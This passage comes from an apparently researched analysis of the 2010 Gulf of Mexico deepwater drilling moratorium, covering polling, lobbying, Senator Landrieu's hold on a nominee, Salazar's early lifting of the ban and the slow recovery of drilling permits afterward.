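A Rasmussen poll of 500 likely voters later that month gave similar results, with 79% favoring offshore drilling and 72% favoring deepwater drilling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Most Louisianans support off-shore drilling, including deepwater projects* (2010). Rasmussen's release, reposted in Prairie Pundit's *79% support offshore drilling in Louisiana* (2010), put national support for offshore drilling at 60%, down from 72% before the spill. Support in Louisiana had barely changed since early April.

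Floridians reacted far more strongly. In June, a Quinnipiac poll found that 42% of them favored more offshore drilling and 51% opposed it. About six weeks earlier, the figures had been 66% and 27%, according to HuffPost's *Support For Offshore Drilling Plummets In Florida*. But in August, Public Policy Polling (2010) found that Floridians again favored drilling, by 48% to 44%.

None of these state polls asked about the moratorium, but sociologists at the University of New Hampshire did. *In the Wake of the Spill* (Hamilton, Safford and Ulrich, 2012) reports their telephone survey of coastal residents, conducted between 29 July and 30 September 2010. They interviewed 1,017 people in Plaquemines and Terrebonne parishes in Louisiana and 1,006 in three counties of the Florida Panhandle (University of New Hampshire, *Gulf Coast oil spill*, 2012). They asked whether people favored a moratorium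 that would halt deepwater drilling "until new safety requirements are met". Across both states, 39% did and 51% did not.

Most of that opposition came from Louisiana. In a regression comparing people of similar age, income, politics and employment, the odds of favoring the moratorium were 82% lower in the Louisiana parishes than in the Florida counties. If half of a group of Floridians favored it, about 15% of otherwise similar Louisianans would.

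Partisanship can't explain the gap, since the two samples were almost equally Republican. Jobs explain only some of it. Having an oil worker in the family cut the odds of support by about half, but the gap between the states remained after the researchers controlled for this. Hamilton and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to geography. Louisiana's marshy coast has few beaches to attract tourists, so the region developed around oil and fishing, while Florida's coast developed around tourism. Part of the gap may also come from people who have no relatives on the rigs but still depend on oil workers' income, such as a shopkeeper in Terrebonne whose customers work there.

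People who reported economic harm from the spill were not significantly more likely to support the moratorium. Louisianans reported more harm than Floridians, but a large majority of them still opposed it. Answers showed no systematic change over the two months of interviews, so coastal opinion appears to have been settled well before October.

The survey covered two parishes, one of them among the five most dependent on offshore work, so it probably overstates opposition in Louisiana as a whole. The Florida counties were also atypical because they voted heavily Republican. But the Gulf states clearly differed too much to be treated as one group. Pew Research Center found in June that 47% of people in Louisiana, Mississippi, Alabama and Florida approved of Obama's handling of the leak, more than in the rest of the country. In Jensen's poll of Louisiana alone, only 32% approved of how he had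 handled its aftermath.

### Following the same people before and after

Most polls use new respondents each time, but Bradford Bishop, then a political scientist at Duke University, used a panel survey, which returns to the same people. Bishop (2013), in *Context and Place Effects in Environmental Public Opinion*, compared the panel's answers from September 2008 with those of the roughly 1,200 members who took part again between 17 September and 15 October 2010. The work appeared in the journal *Political Behavior* in 2014 as *Focusing Events and Public Opinion*. A focusing event is a sudden, visible disaster that draws attention to a problem.

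A survey asked a panel of people whether they favored or opposed allowing oil drilling off the US coast. Opposition rose from 24% to 35%, and the share strongly in favor fell from 44% to 20%, though most of the panel still favored drilling.

Bishop tested whether living near the industry affected how people responded. He counted the derrick operators, drill operators and roustabouts (rig laborers) per 1,000 jobs in each metropolitan area, and noted which counties had drilling off their coast. Neither measure predicted people's views on drilling in 2008 after he accounted for politics and other characteristics. In 2010, people in coastal drilling areas with many of these jobs were much less likely to oppose drilling than similar people elsewhere. For a typical moderate who had been somewhat in favor of drilling in 2008, two extra drilling jobs per 1,000 lowered the chance of opposing it in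 2010 by about 17 percentage points.

Neither people in inland oil towns nor people in counties where oil had reached the shore showed such an effect. However, Bishop had very few respondents who lived near oiled beaches but not near the industry, so his study provides little evidence about places like the Florida Panhandle.

Bishop interprets this as community self-interest, with the spill making people think about what drilling did for their local economy. That seems right but incomplete, because the moratorium may have affected opinion as much as the spill did. By September 2010 the government had stopped deepwater drilling for most of the summer, and politicians had spent months warning coastal towns about lost jobs. Bishop's panel can't separate the two effects. The two-year gap also leaves room for other influences, since fuel prices had fallen from their 2008 peak and the presidency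 had changed hands.

Opposition to drilling jumped after the blowout and was close to its old level by August, according to a monthly index that combined many pollsters' questions. However, in Pew's October poll, opposition was still ten points higher than in February.

### How much people cared

None of the four national polls on the ban measured how strongly people felt about it or whether it would affect their vote. CNN's pollsters did ask how strongly people felt about offshore drilling. The share strongly in favor of more drilling fell from 52% in August 2008 to 26% in June 2010, according to figures in Grist's *Public support for offshore drilling continues to plummet* (2010). It was already down to 27% by May, so the drop in overall support between May and June came almost entirely from people who were only mildly in favor.

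Public interest was also short-lived. Bishop found that Google searches for "offshore oil drilling" rose in late April 2010 and stayed high only until July, when news coverage was fading and the ban had three months left. Unlike suppliers with idle boats, most people who had told pollsters they supported the ban probably had no reason to think about it every day until it ended.

Polls count every respondent equally, and they can't show who wrote to a senator, paid for a lobbyist or got a meeting at the Interior Department. But they make it unlikely that Salazar ended the ban early because the public demanded it, since the country was split in August and nearly two thirds of the president's party wanted the ban to stay.

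## The campaign against the ban and the decision to end it early

Polls in early summer showed that opponents of the moratorium were outnumbered, but they were well organized and had far more to lose than most supporters. They filled an arena in Louisiana, forced two votes on the ban in the House of Representatives and held up a senior White House appointment for eight weeks. After Salazar lifted the ban on 12 October, some of them claimed credit. They probably deserve a little, but the administration had planned most of the steps that led to the decision before their pressure peaked.

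### The coalition against the ban

The largest protest, the Rally for Economic Survival, took place on 21 July at the Cajundome, an arena in Lafayette. The Louisiana Oil and Gas Association, the state industry's lobbying group, organized it with support from banks, accountants, waste companies and chambers of commerce. Some workplaces closed so employees could go, and the first 3,000 people were promised free T-shirts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Louisianans rally against oil drilling moratorium*. *Taking a Stand Against the Moratorium* (Van Ryan, 2010) put the crowd at about 11,000. The LSU Reveille's *Latest oil spill news briefs* (2010) reported 15,000, but the arena seats at most 13,000, so the lower figure is more likely.

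Employers helped fill the seats, but many of the workers had their own reasons to be there. Andy Fuquay, a 27-year-old machinist, told the Los Angeles Times that he thought the local economy was at greater risk than the environment. Ian Anderson, a commercial diver, had been without steady work since April because of the spill. Companies now had to protect divers from toxic water and had become reluctant to hire them. Anderson still opposed the ban and thought the blowout was a fluke.

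Louisiana's government was part of the campaign from the start. Houma Times (2010) reported that Governor Bobby Jindal, a Republican, visited a fabrication yard in Houma with affected businesses in June and said that the state was "fighting for economic survival". Scott Angelle, then the acting lieutenant governor, was master of ceremonies at the Lafayette rally and led chants of "Lift the ban!"

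Angelle also led the Gulf Economic Survival Team, a task force founded in June. Its members included local officials, boat companies, engineering firms and small drilling companies. *A matter of survival*, an article in the trade magazine Offshore, describes how the group sent letters, petitions and resolutions to Obama, Salazar and Bromwich. The group later became an independent non-profit, which let it accept private money for lobbying and publicity "aimed at lifting the moratorium", according to a press release quoted in the Houma Times' *Protection vital for future, locals tell Mabus*.

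Ten years later the group wrote in BIC Magazine's *GEST unified voice for the Gulf Coast energy industry* that "our voice was heard" and that the president had then ended the ban. But Offshore reported that the six trips to Washington on which the group's members met Salazar, Bromwich or their staff took place between January and early March 2011. By then the ban was over and the group was complaining about permits.

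Shallow-water drillers joined the campaign, although the ban did not cover them, because they were waiting much longer for permits than before the blowout. By Senator Mary Landrieu's count, the government had approved seven new shallow-water wells in the five months after the ban began, compared with 49 in the five months before. The ban was not quite four months old when she said this, so her comparison slightly exaggerates the drop, but the drop was still very large.

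Landrieu, the ban's most effective opponent in Congress, was a Democrat. So was Charlie Melancon, a Louisiana congressman who also opposed the ban. David Vitter, the Republican senator Melancon was running against that autumn, opposed it just as strongly. The dispute therefore divided Louisiana from Washington much more than it divided the state's parties.

### Money and lobbying

People and political action committees linked to the oil and gas industry gave more than $30 million to congressional candidates in 2009 and 2010, and 77% of it went to Republicans, according to Facing South's *Blocking Reform* (2011). Oilfield service companies, which the ban hurt most, favored Republicans by almost eight to one, Roll Call's *Big Oil Spouts Big Money for GOP Candidates* (2010) reported.

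These donations are weak evidence that the industry bought the decision to lift the ban, because most of the money went to Republicans, who did not run the Interior Department. That money may have made Democrats in oil states more nervous about the election. Landrieu had received $363,950 from the industry since 2005, more than anyone else on the Senate energy committee, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *Oil & Gas Contributions to Senate Energy & Natural Resources Committee* (2010). But most of her constituents supported drilling, so she had good reason to fight the ban even without the donations.

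Spending on federal lobbying is also hard to interpret. Facing South found that it rose from about $80 million in 2007 to nearly $180 million in 2009, but this was before the blowout, when Congress was debating climate legislation. The spill did bring lobbyists new clients, including makers of safety equipment who hoped to influence the new rules, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Drillers Enlist Legions of Lobbyists for Battle Over Offshore Regs*.

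An October 2010 disclosure form, the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2010), apparently came from the Independent Petroleum Association of America, which represents smaller producers. It lists two bills to end the moratorium, one in each chamber, among dozens of others on spills, taxes and climate change. Lobbyists do not have to divide their spending by bill on these forms, so nobody can tell from them how much the industry spent fighting the ban.

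The American Petroleum Institute, the largest oil trade group, ran advertisements and held seven rallies in five states that September, mainly against higher energy taxes. Daniel Weiss of the liberal Center for American Progress Action Fund called the rallies "Astroturf", meaning fake grass-roots politics, because oil company employees filled them. The Lafayette rally deserves some of the same criticism. But surveys that summer found that Louisianans supported drilling and that most people in two coastal parishes opposed the ban, so the industry was mobilizing existing opinion.

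### People who wanted the ban to stay

About a dozen people stood outside the Cajundome with signs reading "We support wildlife and fisheries". Porsha Evans, a radio host, told the Los Angeles Times that relatives who worked on rigs knew that companies took safety shortcuts, and that drilling should stop until someone had checked the rigs. Wallace Senegal, a retiree, wanted drilling to resume, but only once it was safe.

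Fishermen had reason to fear another spill, because Louisiana's seafood industry was suffering from both the oil and customers' doubts about the safety of its catch. Yet few seem to have campaigned for the ban. According to Representative Bill Cassidy, William Reilly, co-chair of the presidential commission, said that the witnesses he had heard opposed it unanimously, "even among the fishermen". Cassidy was arguing against the ban, but the remark fits a coast where the economy had grown up around both oil and fishing.

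Most of the organized support for the ban came from national environmental groups, which had joined the lawsuit on Interior's side and opposed attempts in Congress to weaken the ban. They argued mainly that nobody yet knew what had caused the blowout. No senator helped them the way Landrieu helped the ban's opponents. She belonged to the president's own party and was prepared to block his nominees until she got what she wanted.

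### Hearings and votes in Congress

As chair of the Senate's small business committee, Landrieu held three hearings on the ban. At the first, in Washington in July, Joseph Mason presented his forecast of job losses. A witness from the business data company Dun and Bradstreet said the ban could hurt 780 Lafayette Parish businesses with about 10,500 employees. Landrieu held the second hearing in Lafayette in August because businesses there were among the hardest hit. The administration provided no witnesses for either hearing, although a Commerce Department official attended the second and took notes.

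It finally sent witnesses to the third hearing, on 16 September. The transcript, *Senate Hearing 111-1172* (Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship, 2014), records Landrieu's argument that the government had never treated another industry this way after an accident. She said that other mines had kept working after an explosion killed 29 coal miners in West Virginia that April. She added that airlines had resumed flying four days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The airline example partly undercuts her argument, since the government had grounded every airline, but it supports her complaint that six months was a long time.

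In the House, the ban came to a vote on 30 July as part of a bill on offshore drilling and oil spills.

| Vote | Effect if it became law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Melancon's amendment | Companies could drill despite the ban if Salazar found that they met new safety requirements | Passed, 216–195 |
| Cassidy's motion | The ban would end completely | Failed, 166–239 |
| The whole bill, with Melancon's amendment | Tighter regulation and unlimited liability for spills, with the exemption from the ban | Passed, 209–193 |

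The Congressional Record's *Consolidated Land, Energy, and Aquatic Resources Act of 2010* (2010) records the debate and the first two votes. Only three Republicans supported Melancon's amendment. In the House Natural Resources Committee's *Melancon's Deeply Flawed Amendment on Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), House Republicans objected that it left the decision with the administration. Their objection had merit, because the amendment also preserved Salazar's general power to suspend drilling. About 40 Democrats also voted against it, many of them liberals who presumably thought it too lenient. Earthjustice welcomed the bill in *House Passes Oil Spill Response Legislation* but hoped that Congress would remove the amendment.

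Cassidy quoted the commission's two chairs to support his motion. Reilly had said it was not clear "why it should take so long" to be sure that the rigs were safe. Bob Graham, a former Democratic senator from Florida, had complained that Washington lacked the Gulf Coast's sense of urgency about winding down the ban. Their doubts mattered because they led the investigation that the ban was supposed to wait for. Reilly, however, was a director of the oil company ConocoPhillips who had taken leave to co-chair the commission.

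Representative George Miller, a California Democrat, replied that ending the ban outright would suggest Congress had "learned nothing" from the disaster. At least eight Democrats voted for Cassidy's motion, but it failed by a wide margin.

The Senate never voted on the bill, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Gulf Oil Spill Response* (2010), so none of this became law. But the votes showed Salazar that most of his fellow Democrats in the House opposed simply ending the ban but would let companies drill again once they met stricter safety standards. His decision in October was quite close to this position.

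### Landrieu's hold

On 23 September, Landrieu said she would block a vote on Jacob Lew, Obama's nominee to run the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget. A senator can do this by placing a "hold", a warning that they will object if the Senate tries to confirm the nominee quickly. The majority leader can get around a hold, but doing so takes days of the Senate's time and usually 60 votes.

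Lew had nothing to do with drilling. He was popular, and the budget committee had approved him 22 to one. Landrieu put a hold on his nomination because the administration badly wanted him confirmed, as the office had lacked a confirmed director since the end of July. Fleming (2010) reported for New Orleans public radio that she later called the hold her only leverage.

CBS News reported that Landrieu would release her hold on the OMB nomination only if the administration lifted the ban or changed it significantly. She met Salazar and Bromwich separately on 28 September, but her office said the meetings made no progress, according to Roll Call's *Landrieu Maintains Hold on OMB Nomination* (2010). Senators left that week to campaign for the midterm elections.

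When Salazar lifted the ban two weeks later, Landrieu called it "a good start" but kept her hold. Roll Call's *Landrieu Maintains Hold on Lew Despite End of Drilling Ban* (2010) reported that she wanted to see whether the government would actually issue permits. Robert Gibbs, the White House press secretary, called the hold "unwarranted and outrageous".

Some critics thought Landrieu had changed her demands after winning. Rosen-Amy (2010), in *Lew Confirmed as OMB Director as Landrieu Releases Hold*, wrote that the administration "gave in" and that Landrieu then found a new reason for the hold. The criticism is only partly fair. Her original letter complained about both "actual and de facto moratoria", so slow permitting was part of her case from the beginning. But her stated condition was the end of the ban, so she had less reason to continue the hold once the ban ended.

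Landrieu released her hold on Lew's nomination on 18 November, and the Senate confirmed him that night by voice vote. In her speech, printed in the Congressional Record's *Executive Calendar* (2010), she said she had met Salazar three times in the previous 24 hours. She said the government had issued two permits in the past week and more were coming, and that Salazar had promised to visit Louisiana the following Monday to explain to the industry how it could get back to work.

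The two permits were presumably for shallow water, since BOEMRE did not approve a new deepwater well until February. Harry Reid, the majority leader, praised her work on shallow-water drilling just before she spoke. The Shallow Water Energy Security Coalition (2010) thanked her the same day and said she "certainly got the attention of the White House". The hold therefore produced some results, but the clearest came after the ban ended and concerned permits.

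### Bromwich's report and the decision of 12 October

Salazar had told Bromwich to consult the industry, outside experts and the public, and then report to him by 31 October. BOEMRE (2010) said that Bromwich would use what he learned to recommend changes to the scope or length of the ban.

Bromwich planned seven public forums, in Texas, Alabama, Alaska, California, Florida, Louisiana and Mississippi, according to Hart Energy (2010), but he eventually held eight. The forums were about safety, but opponents also used them to talk about the economy. At the New Orleans forum on 4 August, Angelle told officials that the issue was "JOBS! JOBS! JOBS!", according to Van Ryan.

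On 30 September, Interior issued two rules. The drilling safety rule covered well design, the use of drilling fluids, and tests of wells and blowout preventers. The workplace safety rule gave companies a year to set up formal systems for managing hazards. Bromwich delivered his report the next day, a month early. He gave Salazar several options and recommended lifting the ban completely.

Salazar agreed eleven days later. He gave his reasons in the Interior Department's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*, a four-page memorandum:

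- The new rules dealt with the suspected causes of the blowout.
- BP had agreed to share the equipment it had developed to contain the leak, and the major oil companies had promised $1 billion for a permanent containment system.
- BP's well was dead, so more ships and skimmers were free to respond to another spill.

Each company's chief executive had to certify that the company followed the rules. The company also had to show that it had written, enforceable commitments giving it prompt access to containment equipment. BOEMRE intended to inspect each rig before drilling resumed.

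Neither environmentalists nor the oil industry were fully satisfied with the decision. Peter Lehner, who ran the environmental group NRDC, called it "premature" in the group's *Feds Lift Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010) because several investigations into the cause of the disaster were unfinished. The Washington Times (2010) reported that Vitter predicted a "de facto moratorium for months or years". Erik Milito of the American Petroleum Institute accepted that it had made sense "to take a short pause" but wanted the government to issue permits quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. lifts moratorium on deep-water drilling in Gulf of Mexico*.

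### Had the safety conditions been met?

If Salazar lifted the ban because drilling had become safe enough, one would expect him to have done so soon after the new rules and Bromwich's report, and to have dealt with the problems he had used to justify the ban. The timing fits very well. On 27 May, the Interior Department promised in *Salazar Calls for New Safety Measures for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2010) to issue the drilling safety rule within 120 days, by 24 September, and the rule came out six days late. The deadline also supports the safety explanation, because officials chose it before anyone sued, held a rally or blocked a nominee.

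It is less clear that Salazar had solved the problems. Some of the reasons he gave in July for continuing the ban until 30 November still applied when he ended it.

| Reason in July for waiting until 30 November | Position on 12 October |
|---|---|
| Bromwich's report, due by 31 October | Delivered on 1 October |
| New safety rules | Issued on 30 September |
| Time for companies to apply the rules | Only 12 days had passed |
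| Sealing BP's well, expected by mid-August | Done on 19 September |
| Hurricane season, ending on 30 November | Seven weeks left |
| Advice from technical working groups, due within 180 days of the 30-Day Report | Not due until 23 November |

Salazar did not mention the hurricane season or the working groups in his October memorandum. The hurricane season mattered less once BP's well was dead, because a storm could no longer interrupt the collection of its oil. Companies still had to comply with the rules before they could drill, even after the ban was lifted.

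Containment was the hardest of Salazar's three original concerns to reconcile with ending the ban early. The industry had promised a $1 billion system but not yet built it, and BOEMRE was still working out how to make companies guarantee access to equipment. Salazar himself wrote that government and industry "must do additional work" on containment. But in July he had said that workable plans might be enough, even without a complete system. In October he made containment a condition of each permit instead of a reason to keep the ban for every company. This was a reasonable way to end the ban without letting unprepared companies drill, though he could have waited until access to the equipment was guaranteed.

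Interior had also said in May that every rig would need a second set of blind shear rams within a year. By October, it expected to include that requirement in later rules. Salazar had never made the second set a condition for ending the ban, but he lifted the ban with this part of the safety program unfinished.

### The commission had not finished

The Interior Department announced in May that the ban would last until the presidential commission "has completed its six-month review". The commission did not publish its report until January 2011. By this stricter test, based on the ban's original purpose, Salazar ended the ban three months too soon, and the environmental groups were right to object.

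But he had already abandoned that standard in the July Directive, where he wrote that Interior did not intend to suspend drilling "until all investigations have been completed" and that he needed only their preliminary results. Even the full ban, which was due to end on 30 November, would have expired about six weeks before the commission reported.

Salazar therefore made his important retreat in July, when he set a fixed end date for the ban, asked for a report and gave himself the option to end the ban early. The companies' lawsuit had forced him to write a new order, and the commission's own chairs came to doubt that the rigs needed such a long halt. If the ban's opponents influenced how it ended, their greatest effect may have been on the July order. However, there is no record of why Salazar added the option to end the ban early, and a sensible official might have included one anyway.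 He also kept the option to extend the ban.

### A dead well and spare skimmers

Salazar's argument about spill response depended on the Macondo well. If it was sincere, he should have become more willing to allow drilling once the well was sealed and the cleanup fleet was shrinking, and he did. BP finished sealing the well on 19 September, and the ban ended 23 days later.

This was the biggest change in the facts since July, and neither the industry nor the White House could have invented it for political reasons. Salazar may have had other considerations, but lifting the ban would have been much harder while BP's response was still using most of the skimmers in the Gulf.

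The sealing of the well can't fully explain why the ban ended when it did. In July, Salazar had expected BP to seal the well by mid-August and still planned to keep the ban for another three and a half months after that. BP took a month longer than he expected, yet the ban ended earlier than he had planned. Sealing the well removed one obstacle to lifting the ban, but Salazar still had to decide that he had made enough progress on drilling safety and containment.

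### Pressure from the Gulf

The administration left the ban unchanged after the rally, the House votes and Landrieu's first two hearings. If pressure from Louisiana ended the ban, one would expect the administration to make concessions when the pressure was strongest and to get something in return, but at first it did neither. Officials had gone ahead with the ban even though they expected it to eliminate around 23,000 jobs. By September their forecast was much lower, which made the economic argument for lifting the ban weaker than it had been in July.

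Landrieu's hold on Lew's nomination is a more plausible explanation, because it came only 19 days before the ban ended. But Interior must already have done most of the work on the new rules by then, since Bromwich's report came just eight days after the hold. Landrieu also met both men on 28 September, when the Senate could still have confirmed Lew before it left. That was the best time for a deal, but they did not reach one.

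Landrieu kept her hold on Lew's nomination after 12 October, which makes a completed bargain very unlikely. If Salazar had agreed to lift the ban in exchange for an end to the hold, the White House would have expected her to release it, and Gibbs would hardly have attacked her in public that day. The November agreement, by contrast, came after three meetings in a day. Salazar made a specific promise, and Landrieu released the hold at once.

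But this test does not rule out a weaker kind of influence. The Senate was away in October, so Landrieu lost nothing by waiting until it returned. The administration may have lifted the ban partly in the hope that she would relent, and misjudged what she wanted. It may also have been tired of the argument. An Associated Press story, excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Obama Administration Lifts Deepwater Drilling Ban* (2010), described the administration as "under heavy pressure" from the industry and others on the coast. That is surely true, but it does not show that the pressure decided the date.

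### The election and the lawsuit

The ban was due to end four weeks after the midterm elections on 2 November. Salazar lifted it three weeks before the vote and told reporters that "we are open for business". An administration worried about the elections would want to end the ban before them, and to announce it in a way that voters would notice.

Philip Radford of Greenpeace called the decision "pure politics of the most cynical kind", while Gibbs said it was part of "the natural policy process". Thomas Pyle of the Institute for Energy Research, which supported the industry, also thought it was "about politics and headlines", but he complained that the decision would not put anyone back to work. The Washington Times quoted all three.

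It was unclear whether lifting the ban early would help Democrats politically. The country was evenly split on the ban in August, and most Democrats wanted to keep it. Lifting it could help Democrats in Louisiana and perhaps elsewhere on the Gulf, but it risked annoying environmentalists everywhere else. Still, Democrats could say the ban was over without much danger of a new blowout before the election, since Bromwich said that drilling would not resume that week or the next and expected the first permits by the end of the year.

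The election may well have made Salazar less willing to wait another few weeks. But since May, the safety rules had been due in late September, and the same timing would have suited him in a year without an election. The date alone is not enough to tell whether he ended the ban early because of the election or because of the schedule for the rules.

Salazar also had a legal reason to end the ban quickly. Ensco's challenge to the July Directive was before Judge Feldman, who had already ruled against Interior and said that the new ban was much like the old one. If Salazar lifted the ban before Feldman ruled, he might avoid another defeat and a ruling that limited his power to stop drilling in the future. On the day he ended the ban, he informed Feldman and asked him to take the decision into account.

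This suggests that Interior saw a legal advantage in lifting the ban, but any competent lawyer would have told the judge about it. Salazar had also responded to his earlier defeat by issuing another ban, so Feldman does not seem to have frightened him easily. Only seven weeks of the ban remained, so a second loss would have done less practical damage than the first. The lawsuit probably made waiting less attractive without being reason enough to end the ban early.

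### How much credit the campaign deserves

The ban ended 49 days early, about a quarter of its planned length. The campaign could have gained at most those 49 days from the October decision, and it almost certainly gained less. Under the process that Salazar set up in July, Bromwich's report was due on 31 October. If Bromwich had delivered it then and Salazar had again taken 11 days to act on it, the ban would still have ended 19 days early, on 11 November. The other 30 days came from Bromwich reporting a month ahead of schedule.

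Pressure from the Gulf, the election and the lawsuit could all have encouraged Salazar to hurry. So could the completion of the rules and the end of BP's work on the well, which gave him most of what he needed to report. A reasonable guess is that outside pressure shortened the ban by a month at most, if at all. It seems unlikely that the companies and their allies forced Salazar to end a ban he still thought necessary.

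Vested interests may have had more influence over the July Directive, which included an option to end the ban early, and over permits in November. But they were only part of the coalition against the ban, and it would be misleading to count all of its efforts as industry lobbying. A welder who feared losing his job had an interest in ending the ban, and his senator had an interest in listening to him. Graham also wanted more urgency about winding it down, though he had no obvious financial reason.

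What Salazar and the White House said to each other between 1 and 12 October remains unknown. The Inspector General reconstructed the May decision from emails and interviews, but nobody seems to have investigated the decision to end the moratorium early in the same way. Messages between Bromwich and the White House in September might show whether anyone asked him to finish early, and why.

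## When drilling actually resumed

Lifting the ban on 12 October 2010 did not restart deepwater drilling. On 28 February 2011, 139 days later, BOEMRE, the drilling regulator, approved the first permit for a well of the kind the ban had stopped. That was 276 days after the May Directive, although Salazar had originally planned to stop drilling for 186. The ban ended early, but companies then waited slightly longer for a permit than the ban had lasted.

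Salazar withdrew the order fairly quickly, but drilling was slow to resume. Deepwater permits did not return to their previous rate until the spring of 2012.

### The first permit

Noble Energy, an American oil company, received the February permit for a well in 6,500 feet of water off Louisiana. Bailey wrote in the trade paper Petroleum News that the company had drilled to 13,585 feet when the ban stopped it, that it was aiming for oil at about 19,000 feet, and that BP reportedly owned most of the project. The permit allowed Noble to drill a "bypass" around the plugs in the old hole. Noble described it as the first permit to resume a well suspended during the moratorium.

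Chevron received the first permit for a new exploratory well on 24 March. Six days later, BOEMRE approved a new Shell well, the first under an exploration plan that had passed the tougher reviews introduced since the blowout (BOEMRE, 2011).

BOEMRE had approved a few deepwater permits before February, including one new well in November and another in December. *APDs Approved by Month as of December 31, 2010* (2011), a tally of applications for permits to drill, labels both as work the ban had always allowed. The most sensible date for the restart is 28 February, because the ban had stopped work on Noble's well, though one could also choose November or late March.

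### Showing that a blowout could be contained

When Salazar lifted the ban, he required companies to show that they could get containment equipment promptly, but he left the details for later. The Interior Department (2010) issued a notice on the subject on 8 November. It added guidance on 13 December, according to *Oil and Gas* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. So companies applied for permits without full instructions for the first two months after the ban.

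The notice covered floating rigs and any other rig with its blowout preventer on the seabed. A company had to show that it could obtain and deploy the equipment. BOEMRE's *Approval Requirements for Activities* lists what the regulator looked at, including containment domes, underwater robots, ships to collect the oil and equipment for clearing wreckage. The regulator had found that the main weakness in companies' spill plans was a lack of equipment for containing oil at the seabed.

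The most important item was the capping stack, a smaller device similar to a blowout preventer. A crew lowers it onto a well that has blown out, then slowly closes its outlets until the flow stops. BP finally stopped the Macondo leak with one, but few existed at the time.

Companies also had to check whether a well could withstand being capped. Capping a well raises the pressure inside it, and a weak one may burst underground and leak oil through the seabed. Interior and the industry developed software to test for this. GAO reported that companies had strengthened their well designs at least 12 times because of the results. This is some of the best evidence that the delay made wells safer.

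### Two shared pools of equipment

The industry formed two non-profit groups to share capping stacks and fleets of ships, since it would make little sense for every company to keep its own for an event that might never happen.

ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell founded the Marine Well Containment Company, and BP joined later, according to Offshore's *Gulf activity picks up the pace post-Macondo*. By early 2012 the company had ten members with equal shares and votes. Together they had drilled about 70% of the Gulf's deepwater wells from 2007 to 2009. The Helix Well Containment Group had 24 members, many of them smaller companies. It relied on equipment from Helix, a deepwater services company that had helped respond to the BP spill. Noble used the Helix group's capping stack for its February permit.

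Both groups also served non-members for a fee, and their members promised to help each other in a blowout. The newest stacks could withstand 15,000 pounds per square inch and work in 10,000 feet of water. According to Interior officials, every company that had received a permit under the November notice had a contract with at least one of the groups.

The equipment was mostly existing technology adapted for the purpose, which helps explain how the industry had it ready within a year. Interior took longer to work out how to check it. Its reviewers used a one-page checklist to judge, for example, whether a plan dealt "adequately" with debris, but the checklist did not define "adequately". Interior first tested a company's containment plan in an unannounced drill in September 2011, about seven months after it began approving wells. GAO thought there was still only limited assurance that companies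 were ready.

BOEMRE dated the first successful demonstration of containment to mid-February 2011, and Noble received its permit about two weeks later. The timing suggests that containment had been holding up the first permits. Offshore likewise reported that companies had to wait for an approved system.

Containment cannot explain all of the delay. Permits for new shallow-water wells had already slowed to about two a month between June and September, before the containment notice was issued, so the new safety paperwork was evidently enough to slow permitting by itself. Shallow-water permits recovered to six in October, well before deepwater permits did.

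### Monthly permits before and after

The table shows how many new deepwater wells the regulator approved each month. The figures for 2009 and 2010 come from the permit tally, and the later ones come from *Status of Gulf of Mexico Well Permits* by the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). BSEE took over drilling permits when Interior split BOEMRE in two in October 2011. The two sources give the same number of new wells for the months they both cover, so it is reasonable to join them.

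| Month | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 11 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| February | 9 | 7 | 2 | 22 |
| March | 4 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| April | 9 | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| May | 4 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| June | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| July | 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| August | 4 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| September | 6 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| October | 4 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| November | 4 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| December | 12 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 76 | 32 | 38 | 112 |

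The regulator approved 71 new deepwater wells in the 12 months to the end of April 2010 and 34 in the 12 months from November 2010. The 12-month total did not pass 71 again until April 2012, two years after the blowout and 18 months after the ban ended.

The total for 2012 was unusually high, perhaps because companies were catching up. From 2013 to 2020 the regulator approved between 52 and 69 new deepwater wells a year. It approved 47 in 2025 and 40 in the first ten months of 2026, according to BSEE's *Status of Well Permits in the Gulf of America* (the US government's current name for the Gulf of Mexico). A fall so long after the ban surely has more to do with oil prices and companies' other options than with anything Salazar did in 2010.

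### Why people quoted such different numbers

A single well can need several permits, and BSEE counts them in separate categories:

- A new well is an original hole from the seafloor to a target.
- A bypass goes around a mechanical problem in an existing hole to reach the same target.
- A sidetrack leaves an existing hole for a different target, or for another part of the same one.
- A revision changes the plan for any of these, for example because a test shows that the crew should set a pipe deeper.

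Revised permits are by far the most common type, and before the blowout the regulator typically approved them within about a day. Counting them makes drilling activity look much higher. The following figures, all from BOEMRE's *Status of Drilling Permits Subject to Enhanced Safety and Environmental Requirements*, cover deepwater permits between the end of the ban and 29 June 2011.

| What is counted | Number |
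|---|---|
| Permits of every type | 98 |
| Permits that required containment | 57 |
| Separate wells covered by those 57 permits | 17 |
| Permits for new wells | 9 |

BOEMRE had approved 98 deepwater permits but only nine new wells. At the old rate it would have approved about 50 new wells in that time, so the number of new wells gives a better idea of how far drilling had recovered. But it leaves out wells like Noble's, which companies had started before the ban and were now finishing. A later edition of the same count, *Status of Gulf of Mexico Well Permits*, lists 566 permits requiring containment, for 154 wells, by September 2012.

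The comparison with permitting before the spill also depends on which months are counted. On 1 March 2012, Oil & Gas Journal's *US deepwater permits nearing issuance pace before Macondo oil spill* reported that the government had issued only slightly fewer deepwater permits in the past 12 months than in the same period before the blowout. Greater New Orleans, a business group, found an average of three a month from November 2011 to January 2012, compared with nearly six before the spill, according to Offshore's *GoM E&P activity sees slow, steady resurgence*. The monthly figures are compatible with both claims. The business group's count stopped just before February 2012, when BSEE approved 22 new wells.

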